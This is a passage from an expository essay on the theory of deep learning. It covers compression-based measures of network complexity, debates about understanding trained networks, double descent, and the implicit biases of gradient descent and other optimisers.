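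The theorem also requires the final network to give the training labels at least the probability that someone would assign them if they knew the exact weights and how training produces them. This condition fails if the network fits badly, or if it has memorised so thoroughly that the labels can be inferred from its weights. Yang and colleagues cannot check the condition directly, so they tested whether the regret tracks the generalisation gap. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the regret's correlation with the gap in classification error was 0.92, compared with 0.08 for an earlier estimate of how much information the weights retain about the data. The experiments cover one family of image networks, so they are good evidence that the regret is useful for comparing similar networks, but much weaker evidence for anything broader.

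For language models, the prequential code becomes very long. Much of a text is unpredictable even to an excellent model, and Alice has to send many bits for every surprising word, although the model learns little from it. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which the prequential code for models with 100 million parameters was longer than the raw weights.

The proposed alternative, requential coding, trains a model on data it generates itself. A student model generates numbered samples using a shared random seed. A teacher, usually a copy trained on real data, selects one by a rule that makes the selected samples follow the teacher's probabilities. The code records only the number of the selected sample, and the student trains on it. Suppose the student assigns a coin a 50% chance of heads and the teacher assigns it 75%. Encoding a particular series of tosses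 with the student's probabilities takes 1 bit per toss. Identifying the selected series among the student's samples, so that heads come up 75% of the time, takes about 0.19 bits per toss when the series is long. If the two models assign the same probabilities, the code needs close to zero bits per toss, however random the tosses are.

Measured this way, language models trained with the usual ratio of data to parameters take about 1 bit per parameter. Larger models reached a given loss with fewer bits than smaller ones, even as the parameter count grew a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues caution that part of this advantage comes from the extra computation used to decode a larger model. Their code describes the student, not the teacher, and never gets shorter when the student forgets something. They calculate the code's length without producing the code, because finding the right samples would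 take far too long.

### When the complexity comes from computation

Lillicrap and Kording's example of Go does not fit their claim that most of a model's information comes from the world. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, started with only the rules and generated all its training data by playing against itself. The data term in the bound therefore disappears, leaving the rules, the code and the seed, which are all short. Yet the weights take up megabytes and encode a great deal of knowledge about openings and tactics.

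Kolmogorov complexity cannot capture the contrast between tic-tac-toe and Go, because it ignores running time, and Go is complex only for a player with limited time. One short program, which tries every possible continuation, plays both games perfectly. It finishes quickly in tic-tac-toe, but in Go it would never finish, because even the reasonably likely games number about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ by Lillicrap and Kording's rough estimate.

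Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build the time limit into the definition. They consider only programs that can generate data like X, and compute its probability, within a time T. Among these they choose the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

which is the two-part description length again, averaged over the possible data and now with a deadline. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, and the second term is their time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with this much time can extract, and entropy measures what still looks random.

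Finzi and colleagues illustrate the difference with cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells that are either on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell based on its own state and the states of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so any of them can be specified in 8 bits. The researchers trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps.

| Rule | What happened in training | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
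|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model quickly learned to predict the result | Low | Low |
| 30 | The model made no progress | Low | High |
| 54 | The model kept improving slowly | High | Medium |

Three equally short rules for generating data thus led models to learn very different amounts. Under rule 54, moving patterns form and collide, and a model without time to simulate every step does better if it learns how they behave. A second kind of model, which worked through the intermediate steps, apparently discovered the simple rule once it had enough computation, and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly. A model may therefore need a complicated program because it lacks the computation to run the simple one.

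Nobody can search through all programs that meet the time limit, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate their length. Their quick estimate is the prequential code's regret, or the area under the loss curve above its final value, and their more careful one is the requential code. The quick estimate is usually several times larger, and since it subtracts one upper bound from another, it need not be an upper bound itself. The two estimates mostly rank similar datasets in the same order. The theory is also less developed than the experiments. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that the epiplexity of some data grows with the size of the data, but they can guarantee only logarithmic growth.

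The result supports Lillicrap and Kording's view that a trained network can contain far more than one would expect from its code. But it also counts against their argument, because some of the complexity comes from computation that nobody can shortcut, and the complexity of the world does not explain that part.

### Counting computations

In *The Big Data razor*, López-Rubio (2020) proposes judging a learning method by how much computation it uses. He rewrites Ockham's maxim as follows: "Computations should not be multiplied beyond necessity." He applies it to the whole learning system, including data collection, the hardware, the model, the learning algorithm and the prediction procedure.

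His main argument concerns scale. Suppose one algorithm's running time is proportional to the number of examples, n, and another's to n². For example, the first might fit 1,000 parameters in 1,000n operations, and the second only 10 parameters in 10n² operations.

| Examples | Linear algorithm, 1,000 parameters | Quadratic algorithm, 10 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million operations | 10 million operations |
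| 1 billion | 1 trillion operations | 10 quintillion operations |

On a computer that performs a trillion operations per second, the first algorithm finishes the larger job in one second, while the other takes about four months. The slower algorithm's model is simpler by parameter count, but nobody with a billion examples would use it. López-Rubio concludes that practitioners care about a model's structure mainly because it gives a rough idea of how much computation training will take. His measure also works for methods that have no fixed number of parameters and for those that assign no probabilities, where several older criteria do not apply.

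He goes further, arguing that algorithms are impractical for very large datasets if their computation grows faster than linearly with the amount of data. Language models complicate this claim. Finzi and colleagues estimate that training takes about 6ND operations for N parameters and D tokens, which is linear in D if the model size is fixed. But Qiu and colleagues follow the common practice of using 20 tokens per parameter, so N grows with D. Training then takes about 0.3D² operations, and ten times the data requires a hundred times the computation. Developers accept this because the larger models predict better. López-Rubio allows for such trade-offs, as does the phrase "beyond necessity", but the razor provides no rule for how much accuracy justifies how much computation.

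A model that requires little computation isn't necessarily easy to understand. Looking up an answer in a huge table takes very little computation, but the table doesn't explain the answer. López-Rubio and Lillicrap and Kording would disagree about whether a large language model is simple, since the recipe for producing it is fairly short but takes an enormous amount of computation to carry out. López-Rubio says practitioners no longer look for the true model, only for an accurate one that their computing resources can handle. He doesn't claim that models requiring less computation are more likely to be true.

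He also describes fine-tuning, which weakens one of Lillicrap and Kording's arguments. They thought that a trained network's architecture and weights were of little use beyond the task it already does. In fine-tuning, engineers retrain a small part of the network for a new task, which saves most of the original computation. The weights are therefore useful even to someone who could never afford to train the network from scratch.

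### A recipe does not explain an answer

Ierusalem and Senin (2019), in *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, reply to Lillicrap and Kording that understanding a network's code is different from understanding the network. They compare treating the two as the same to claiming to understand the brain because one knows the physics. They also doubt that compactness is what makes code understandable. Even if a model had 1,000 weights and 10,000 lines of code, they think people would understand the code better, because a programmer who finds a mistake in it can trace the effects on everything else. Someone who chooses a poor architecture often cannot explain why it was poor or how it affected the network. They would accept that people understand neural networks if, for example, people could predict a network's performance on a task from its properties.

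Few sciences meet this high standard, but the main objection doesn't depend on it. Lillicrap and Kording grant the premise when they say they cannot explain how a network classifies an image. Suppose the same recipe, run with two different seeds, produces two networks that classify one photograph differently. A description of the recipe that leaves out the seed applies equally to both networks, so it can't explain the difference. Adding the seed determines each network's answer, but the only general way to find that answer is to train the network and test it on the photograph.

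The short code used to train networks to add modulo 113 contains nothing about the rotations that researchers found in the trained weights, so a description of training can leave out much of how the trained network works. But the algorithm these networks learned takes only a few lines to state, which is a reason not to be too pessimistic about explaining trained networks. Lillicrap and Kording expect such cases when the task itself is simple, and they leave open the possibility that someone will find a compact language for the harder cases.

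### Training is hard to understand too

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, question whether researchers understand even the training process. They distinguish the opacity of a network's predictions from what they call learning opacity, which means not understanding how the weights change during training. They argue that both remain even when researchers have all the code, data and settings. Training has three features that also make natural systems such as the weather or an ecosystem hard to understand.

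The first is sensitivity to the starting point. Stein and Raidl illustrate it with a rule that repeatedly replaces x with 4x(1 − x). After ten steps, starting at 0.51 gives 0.530, while starting at 0.52 gives 0.996. The rule is easy to understand, but its results are hard to predict without calculating them. In neural networks, they say, the method of choosing the random starting weights matters more than the exact values. In one experiment, a network trained successfully when its starting weights came from a bell curve of one width but failed to train when the width was different. In another, the choice of method changed the test error of tanh networks by up to 12 percentage points.

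The slope of a tanh unit is 1 when its input is 0 but only about 0.01 when its input is 3. The update to an incoming weight is proportional to this slope, so a unit that starts with an input near 3 learns about a hundred times more slowly than one that starts with an input near 0.

Training also involves feedback. For the two-weight network trained on a single point, with loss (uv − 1)², the derivative of the loss is 2v(uv − 1) with respect to u and 2u(uv − 1) with respect to v. Each weight's next step therefore depends on the other weight, which is also changing. In a large network, every step can depend on millions of weights, and researchers rarely find a formula for the path the weights take. They have to generalise from experiments, with the risk of biased designs and results that others cannot reproduce.

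Finally, training depends on the data and their order. Networks that learned to classify simple shapes before irregular ones generalised differently from networks that saw the irregular ones throughout. In an experiment by Koh and Liang, an imperceptible change to one training image flipped a network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because removing its sources would change how networks learn. They also doubt whether Kolmogorov complexity is the right tool for studying it. A program's length is a poor guide to how its behaviour unfolds, as the rule for x shows.

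Their evidence leaves open the possibility that some aspects of training are predictable. Researchers may be unable to predict individual weights but still able to predict how fast the loss will fall, just as a weather forecaster who cannot predict next month's rain can still say that July will be warmer than January. The studies of starting weights also led to better ways of choosing them, which practitioners widely adopted. Stein and Raidl suggest looking for the right level of detail at which to describe training. Their argument does, however, undermine an assumption in Lillicrap and Kording's case, because being able to read and modify the learning rule is a different kind of understanding from being able to foresee what it will do.

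### Which questions each explanation answers

Suppose a network labels a photograph of a red balloon "apple". An explanation based on the training process might be that the training data contained many red apples and few red balloons. We can test this by adding photographs of red balloons to the data and retraining. If the error becomes rare, the explanation was probably right about why networks trained this way make it, and we have also learned how to train a better network.

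A mechanistic explanation might be that the network's output depended on the round shape and the colour but not on the string. Researchers can test this on the same network by editing the photograph or changing the units involved. Retraining cannot replace this test because it produces a different network, which may get the photograph right for some other reason.

| Question | Where to look for the answer |
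|---|---|
| How can someone build another network like this one? | The recipe and the data |
| Why do networks trained this way tend to make this error? | The training process, compared across several runs |
| Why did this network give this answer? | The mechanism inside the network |
| What would happen if someone changed this unit? | The mechanism inside the network |
| How much regularity did the network find in its data? | The prequential or requential code |
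| Can we afford to train it on ten times the data? | The computational cost |

People deciding whether to trust a particular network with a particular decision mostly need to know how its mechanism works, but people designing the next network often don't. Explanations of the mechanism and of the training process can also support each other. If a mechanism seems unaffected by strings, and the training data contain almost no strings, each finding makes the other more believable.

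The training recipe and a set of experiments can't answer every question about the process. We can tell from the gradient formulas alone where training ends for the million-unit network that started at zero. When a network starts from random weights and could fit its data in countless ways, a comparable explanation requires working out which of those solutions gradient descent will reach.

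## How training selects among solutions that fit perfectly

Every solution that fits the training data perfectly has zero training loss, so the loss does not distinguish solutions that would predict new data well from the many that would predict it badly. The solution that training reaches depends on other parts of the process, such as the starting weights and the learning rule.

### Fitting random labels

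Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several image networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained the networks again, without changing the architecture, the optimiser or its settings. The table shows the results without any explicit regularisation. With the correct labels, all three networks fitted the training photographs perfectly.

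| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, correct labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the networks trained on random labels had learned nothing useful for new photographs. Memorising the random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training photographs and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network got 95.2% of the random labels right. The CIFAR-10 networks could also fit images of pure noise. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

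The Inception network's generalisation gap was about 14 percentage points with the correct labels and 90 with random ones, although the model class and optimiser were the same. No quantity that ignores the labels, such as the capacity of the class, can explain this difference. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why it also can't be attributed to gradient descent reaching only a small, simple part of the class. In a simple class, training error is close to true error. Random labels force the true error up to 90%, so the training error should also have been high, but it was zero.

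Explicit regularisation doesn't fully explain why networks generalise either. Weight penalties and randomly cropped copies of the photographs raised Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.75% to 89.05%. The effect was much larger on ImageNet, where accuracy was 59.8% without regularisation, 72.95% with altered copies of the photographs alone, and 77.84% with all the regularisers. But even 59.8% is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, so something else must account for much of the network's accuracy.

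Networks trained on random labels may still learn something about the images. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), researchers trained networks on random labels first and then on new photographs with real labels. The first stage helped or hurt the second, depending on the settings.

### Double descent

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended the U-shaped curve of test error past the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model first fits its training data perfectly. Their clearest case is a network with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and fixed, so that training adjusts only the outgoing weights. They trained it on 10,000 handwritten digits. As they added hidden units, test error fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 units, where the model had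 just enough weights to fit every example but could not classify new digits at all. With still more units, test error fell again, below its earlier minimum.

Past the threshold, many settings of the weights fit the data. Belkin and colleagues chose the one with the smallest norm, which is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose the only training example has a single feature of 0.1 and label y. The only weight that fits is 10y, so an error of 1 in the label moves the weight by 10. If we add a second feature with value 1, the smallest weights that fit are about 0.10y and 0.99y, and the same error moves them by a distance of only about 1. A model with just enough weights has to fit the noise even if that takes large weights, and extra weights let it fit the same noise with smaller ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly describes the peak as a surge in the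 predictions' sensitivity to the sample. It adds that double descent does not mean larger models always generalise better.

Belkin and colleagues also fitted ten data points with a single input variable, using ReLU units at random positions. The norm of the weights, adjusted for the number of units, was about 695 with 40 units and about 159 with 4,000, and the curve with 4,000 looked much smoother. A larger class contains more functions that fit the data, so the smallest norm among them can be lower.

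Belkin and colleagues also found a double-descent curve when they trained every weight of a one-hidden-layer network on 4,000 digits. With ten outputs per digit, the network has 40,000 numbers to match, and the threshold for matching them all came at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. The training did not explicitly require a solution with a small norm, and they say only that the result is compatible with the conjecture that ordinary training favours one. Theorists can derive the double-descent curve rigorously for linear regression, fixed random features and kernel methods. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a complete theory of the curves seen in experiments "remains elusive".

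### Counting effective parameters

Double descent looks less surprising once we examine what the extra parameters do. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) repeated Belkin and colleagues' experiments with methods other than neural networks. One experiment used decision trees, which sort cases into groups called leaves and predict the average label in each leaf. Belkin and colleagues had added leaves to a single tree until it could grow no further, then added more trees and averaged their predictions.

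Curth and colleagues varied leaves and trees separately. With a fixed number of trees, adding leaves gave the usual U-shaped error curve or one that fell and levelled off. With a fixed number of leaves, adding trees only reduced the error. The second descent began where they switched from adding leaves to adding trees, so switching earlier could move the peak or remove it.

The same analysis works for linear regression with random features, though the switch is harder to see. With n training examples and more than n features, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to an ordinary regression on n combinations of the features. Extra features improve these combinations but do not create more of them. Curth and colleagues produced several peaks by controlling the numbers of combinations and extra features separately.

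They then replaced the raw parameter count with an effective one. All the methods they studied predict with a weighted sum of the training labels, s₁y₁ + … + sₙyₙ. The effective number of parameters is

n × the average of (s₁² + … + sₙ²) over new inputs.

For example, a tree with only one training example in each leaf predicts the label of a single example for a new input, so one weight is 1, the others are 0, and the effective number is n. If two such trees pick different examples, their average gives each example a weight of ½. The squared weights add up to ½, so the effective number falls to n/2, even though the two trees together have twice as many leaves as one. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the effective number, the curve was U-shaped again for trees, boosting and linear regression.

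This is a good reason not to treat double descent in these methods as refuting the classical trade-off, but it explains less well why the larger models predict well. The sum of squared weights measures how strongly noise in the labels affects a prediction, so the new horizontal axis tracks one of the main causes of the error on the vertical axis. The shape of the curve also depends on the measure, since random forests kept their second descent under Allerbo and Schön's measure. Curth and colleagues did not test neural networks and left open whether their account extends to them.

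### Gradient descent and the smallest solution

Belkin and colleagues asked for the minimum-norm solution when they fitted their random features. In linear regression, gradient descent can find it without any such instruction. Take the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and a single training example with features (1, 2) and label 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it perfectly, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). The loss is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², and its gradient is

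2(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) × (1, 2).

Every step is therefore a multiple of (1, 2), the features of the example. If training starts at (0, 0), the weights have the form (a, 2a). They fit the example when a + 4a = 5, so training ends at (1, 2). If training starts at (1, 0), the weights have the form (1 + a, 2a), which fit when a = 0.8, so training ends at (1.8, 1.6). In both cases gradient descent reaches the perfect fit closest to where it started. When it starts at zero, that is the fit with the smallest norm.

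With more examples, each step is a sum of multiples of their feature lists, so from a zero start the weights always remain such a sum. The set of all these sums is the span of the data. Suppose w is a perfect fit in the span and w + v is any other perfect fit. Both give the same outputs on the training examples, so v is at right angles to every example and therefore to w. By Pythagoras's theorem,

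‖w + v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖²,

and w has the smallest norm. Zhang and colleagues use the same fact about the span for stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from only one or a few examples. (Sterkenburg and colleagues would call this preference an inductive bias, because they reserve "regularisation" for methods that sacrifice some fit.)

The result depends on the learning rule. Coordinate descent changes one weight at a time, here the one with the largest gradient. Adam, a popular optimiser, divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so in this example it moves both weights by the same amount, if we ignore a tiny constant in its formula. The last column gives each solution's prediction for a new input with features (2, 1).

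| Training method | Start | Weights reached | Prediction at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 4 |
| Gradient descent | (1, 0) | (1.8, 1.6) | 5.2 |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 0) | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 |
| Adam | (0, 0) | (1.67, 1.67) | 5 |

All four solutions fit the training example perfectly. When the weights start at zero, gradient descent minimises the sum of their squares, coordinate descent minimises the sum of their absolute values, and Adam minimises the larger of the two absolute values. Anyone who says that training prefers small solutions therefore has to specify how they measure size.

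They also have to specify the units. Suppose we divide the second feature by ten, as if we had switched from millimetres to centimetres. The example's features are now (1, 0.2), and gradient descent from zero ends at a multiple of them, (a, 0.2a), with 1.04a = 5. The weights are about 4.81 and 0.96. Since the second weight now multiplies x₂/10, the learned function in the original units is about

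4.81x₁ + 0.10x₂

instead of x₁ + 2x₂. For the new input (2, 1) it predicts 9.7 instead of 4. Both functions have the smallest norm in their own units. No fact about the data changed, so "low norm" cannot be a property of the function alone.

The choice of features can matter more than the norm. Zhang and colleagues used a standard kernel method to compute a minimum-norm solution for classifying handwritten digits, with a test error of 1.2%. When they first transformed the images with wavelets, which pick out edges and textures, the error fell to 0.6%, even though the norm rose from about 220 to 390. They conclude that minimum norm is "only a very small piece of the generalization story".

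### The widest margin

Classifiers are usually trained with a different loss, such as the logistic loss. For one example, this is log(1 + e^(−u)), where u is the model's output multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1. The loss shrinks as u grows but never reaches zero, so if a linear classifier can separate the two classes, gradient descent keeps making the weights larger without limit. As with support vector machines, doubling the weights changes no predictions, so the predictions depend only on the weights' direction.

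Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that when gradient descent trains a logistic regression on linearly separable data, the direction of the weights converges to the one with the widest margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. With positive examples at (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) and negative examples at (−0.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, −0.5), the rules "positive if x₁ > 0" and "positive if x₁ + x₂ > 0" both classify all four points correctly. The first has a margin of 0.5. Gradient descent converges to the second, which has the widest possible margin, about 1.41.

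The nearest points determine the direction because each example affects the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−u). If u is 10 for one example and 20 for another, the first has about 22,000 times as much influence. As the weights grow, these ratios grow, until only the points closest to the boundary matter. The final direction therefore does not depend on the starting weights, whereas in linear regression it does. It also does not depend on the step size, provided the steps are small enough for training to converge.

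The direction converges extremely slowly. For almost all datasets, its error shrinks like 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so halving the error requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The training loss falls much faster, roughly like 1/t. Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

| Epochs | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
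|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss rises even while the number of mistakes falls, because larger weights raise the probability the model assigns to its remaining wrong answers. Stopping training when the loss began to rise would have missed most of the improvement.

For linear classifiers, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains why the selected direction generalises by combining Soudry and colleagues' theorem with existing bounds on the error of wide-margin classifiers. But the margin, like the norm, depends on the units. If we multiply the second feature of the four points by 20, the widest-margin rule, converted back to the original units, becomes "positive if 1.5x₁ + 200x₂ > 0". This rule depends almost entirely on the second feature, and it classifies the point (2, −1)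 as negative, whereas the old rule classified it as positive.

The optimiser also affects which solution training reaches. When Soudry and colleagues stretched the second feature of a similar dataset in this way, gradient descent still approached the widest margin in the new units, but Adam had not reached it after two million epochs.

### Low rank

A third line of research concerns matrices with missing entries, such as a table of film ratings with a row for each viewer and a column for each film. If the table has low rank, a few numbers per viewer and per film determine all the ratings, so one can often recover the missing ones. One can fill in the table by writing it as a product of two matrices, W = W₂W₁, and training both by gradient descent on the known entries. This is a two-layer network without an activation function such as tanh or ReLU. If the two matrices are large enough, their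 product can be any matrix of the right size, so the model class is not limited to low-rank matrices.

Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, tried to recover 50 × 50 symmetric matrices of rank 2 from 300 measurements, although such matrices have 1,275 separate entries. Gradient descent came close to the right matrix if it started near zero and took small steps. To explain this, they conjectured that, as the steps and starting weights approach zero, gradient descent finds the perfect fit with the smallest nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions, and the rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. They proved the conjecture only for measurements represented by matrices that commute, meaning that the order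 of multiplication makes no difference.

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, tested the conjecture on 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10 and found that it failed when they revealed few entries. When they revealed many, gradient descent and explicit minimisation of the nuclear norm both recovered the matrix. With few entries, gradient descent found solutions with a larger nuclear norm but a lower effective rank, a version of rank that gives little weight to tiny singular values. These solutions were also closer to the true matrix. The effect was stronger with three layers than with two.

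Arora and colleagues traced this tendency toward low rank to how fast singular values grow. With N layers, a singular value σ changes at a rate that contains the factor σ^(2 − 2/N). With one layer, this factor is the same for all singular values. With two layers, it is 100 times larger for a singular value of 1 than for one of 0.01, and with three layers it is about 460 times larger. A few singular values therefore grow large while the others have barely moved, and if those few are enough to fit the data, training ends with a matrix close to low rank. The derivation assumes infinitesimally small steps and layers that start in balance with one another. Weights that start near zero approximately satisfy the balance assumption.

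Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, then constructed a case in which no norm at all could describe the result. A 2 × 2 matrix has three known entries, and training has to fill in the top-left one, a:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | a | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

Setting a = 0 minimises the nuclear norm and several other standard norms, but the matrix gets closer to rank 1 as a grows.

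| a | Singular values | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 10.1 and 0.099 | 10.2 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 |

With probability at least one half over the random starting weights, training drives a towards infinity, and every norm of the matrix grows with it. The determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix is the product of the two diagonal entries minus the product of the other two, so every perfect fit has a determinant of −1. With two or more layers, a singular value slows down as it approaches zero and never crosses it, so the determinant keeps its starting sign. If that sign is positive, the product of the diagonal entries has to stay above the product of the other two, which approaches 1. The top-left entry, a, therefore has to grow without limit as the bottom-right entry shrinks towards 0.

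A low-rank solution can fill the gaps in a matrix less naturally than a higher-rank one. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) gives a 4 × 4 example in which every known entry is 1 or 100. One perfect fit uses only those two values and has a nuclear norm of 400. Gradient descent started very close to zero instead approaches a rank-1 matrix, which must include entries of 10,000 and has a nuclear norm of 20,002. The rank-1 matrix is the better answer if the true matrix has rank 1, but a very bad one otherwise.

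Rank does have one advantage over norms as a measure of simplicity. Changing the units of a row or column does not affect it.

### Step size and noise

Many of these proofs assume very small steps, but developers use large ones. Large steps can rule out some solutions because gradient descent with step size η cannot settle at a minimum whose sharpness is above 2/η. If we train the network v·max(0, ux) on the point x = 1, y = 1, starting from u = 3.3 and v = 0, tiny steps lead to a minimum near u = 3.31 and v = 0.30, where the sharpness is 22.1. With a step size of 0.1, the sharpness limit is 20, so the weights cannot stay there. They jump back and forth across the minimum, drift towards flatter minima and settle near u = 2.78 and v = 0.36, where the sharpness is 15.7.

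Both runs end with the same function, max(0, x), so the flatter solution predicts no better. In this network, the step size changes the final weights but not the function they compute. In larger networks, it can also change the function. In Gunasekar and colleagues' experiments, for example, both the step size and the starting weights affected which matrix gradient descent found.

The other candidate is the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples, so its steps vary at random around the direction that the full dataset would give. An old argument holds that solutions which generalise badly sit at sharp minima, where this noise prevents training from settling. Arora and colleagues doubt that noise is the main explanation, because networks trained with little or no noise can also generalise well.

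In linear regression, the noise in stochastic gradient descent doesn't change the final result if a perfect fit exists and training converges. Each noisy step is still a combination of the training examples' feature vectors, so the weights never leave the span of those vectors. Once the model fits every example, each example's gradient is zero and the noise disappears. Soudry and colleagues observed a similar result for linear classifiers, where neither stochastic steps nor momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, changed the direction that the weights approached. Later work proved this for stochastic steps.

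In a multi-layer network, the features change during training, so the weights are not confined to a fixed span. Random noise early in training can therefore lead to a different solution, even if the noise has disappeared by the end. It is less clear how much this affects prediction, since the test error in Zhang and Louis's experiments barely depended on the optimiser or its learning rate.

### What carries over to deep networks and transformers

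For deep networks with ReLU units, Soudry and colleagues proved their margin result only under strong conditions. Only one layer may be trained, the loss must go to zero, and after some point no unit may switch between its zero part and its sloping part. The network is then linear in the weights being trained, so the original theorem applies. Their CIFAR-10 network met none of these conditions exactly, because all its layers were trained at once. Its slowly improving error is consistent with a growing margin but does not prove that the margin explains the improvement.

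In follow-up work, Gunasekar and others studied some models in which several layers train together, and found a bias towards weights that achieve a given margin with the smallest norm. Soudry and colleagues note that it is generally unclear what such a bias in the weights implies for the learned function, except in special cases such as deep linear networks. In non-linear networks, many solutions can achieve the same margin with the same norm, so some further bias would have to determine which one training reaches.

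In experiments, Razin and Cohen found that gradient descent also tended towards low rank when they replaced matrices with tensors, which are arrays with more than two dimensions. This extends the evidence slightly, because factorising a tensor corresponds to training a kind of non-linear network that multiplies the outputs of its units together. They hypothesise that a suitable notion of rank for modern networks could be key to explaining generalisation.

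Researchers have since turned to the methods developers use for language models. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (2026) cites studies of Adam, of large step sizes, and of attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each token draws on the others. One of these studies treats AdamW, a variant of Adam, as minimising the loss under a limit on the largest weight. This fits the small example above, in which Adam minimised the larger of the two weights. Another study analyses attention as a way of selecting tokens with the widest margin. Results about one optimiser or component are not enough to predict which function a whole transformer will learn.

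A more basic difference from the models in these theorems is that large language models also never fit their training data perfectly. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the training tokens outnumber the weights, and the unpredictability of text keeps the loss well above zero. Theorems about which perfect fit gradient descent selects therefore do not apply to them directly.

General statements about neural networks often go beyond these results. Buchholz and Raidl (2022), in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that implicit regularisation "pushes hypothesis choice toward simpler prediction rules". They compare it to the philosopher Karl Popper's advice to replace a refuted hypothesis with the simplest one that fits the evidence. The comparison works best for gradient descent on a linear model, where we know exactly what training minimises. Even there, changing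 the units changes which rule is "simplest", and Popper's advice does not specify which units to use.

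## Whether a preference for simple functions explains good prediction

The theorems in the previous section describe which solutions gradient descent selects. But a network's architecture may make simple functions far more common than complicated ones, so that almost any method of fitting the data would tend to find them. In that case, gradient descent would only partly explain the network's good predictions. Identifying the source of the preference would also leave open why simple functions should predict better.

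### From weights to functions

Each setting of a network's weights computes one function, and many settings compute the same one. If we choose the weights at random, the probability of a function is the share of settings that compute it. For example, take a single unit with two yes-or-no inputs, coded as 1 and 0, which outputs "yes" if

b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > 0.

Two such inputs allow 16 functions. The table gives the probability of some of them when we draw b, w₁ and w₂ independently from the same bell curve centred on zero.

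| Function | Share of random weights |
|---|---|
| Always yes | 27.7% |
| Always no | 27.7% |
| Yes if the first input is yes | 4.8% |
| Yes only if both inputs are no | 4.2% |
| Yes only if both inputs are yes | 1.5% |
| Yes only if the inputs differ | 0% |

A learner with no preferences would give each function 6.25%. Without any training, the unit gives the two constant functions more than half the total. No single unit can compute the last function, but larger networks can. The shares depend on how we code the inputs. If we wrote "no" as −1 instead of 0, the fourth and fifth functions would be equally likely.

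### Weakening the preference

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, applied the same idea to functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The network had ten layers of 40 tanh units and could in principle compute every one of these functions. The researchers set its weights at random 100 million times. Each time, they wrote the resulting function as a string of 128 bits and estimated the string's complexity with a Lempel–Ziv measure. The probability of a function fell exponentially as its complexity rose, and other complexity measures gave similar results.

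Earlier studies had also found that networks prefer simple functions, but nobody could change the strength of this preference much, so some other property of the networks might have explained their good predictions. Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference by drawing the weights from wider bell curves. As the curve widens, a tanh network moves from an ordered regime to a chaotic one, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer.

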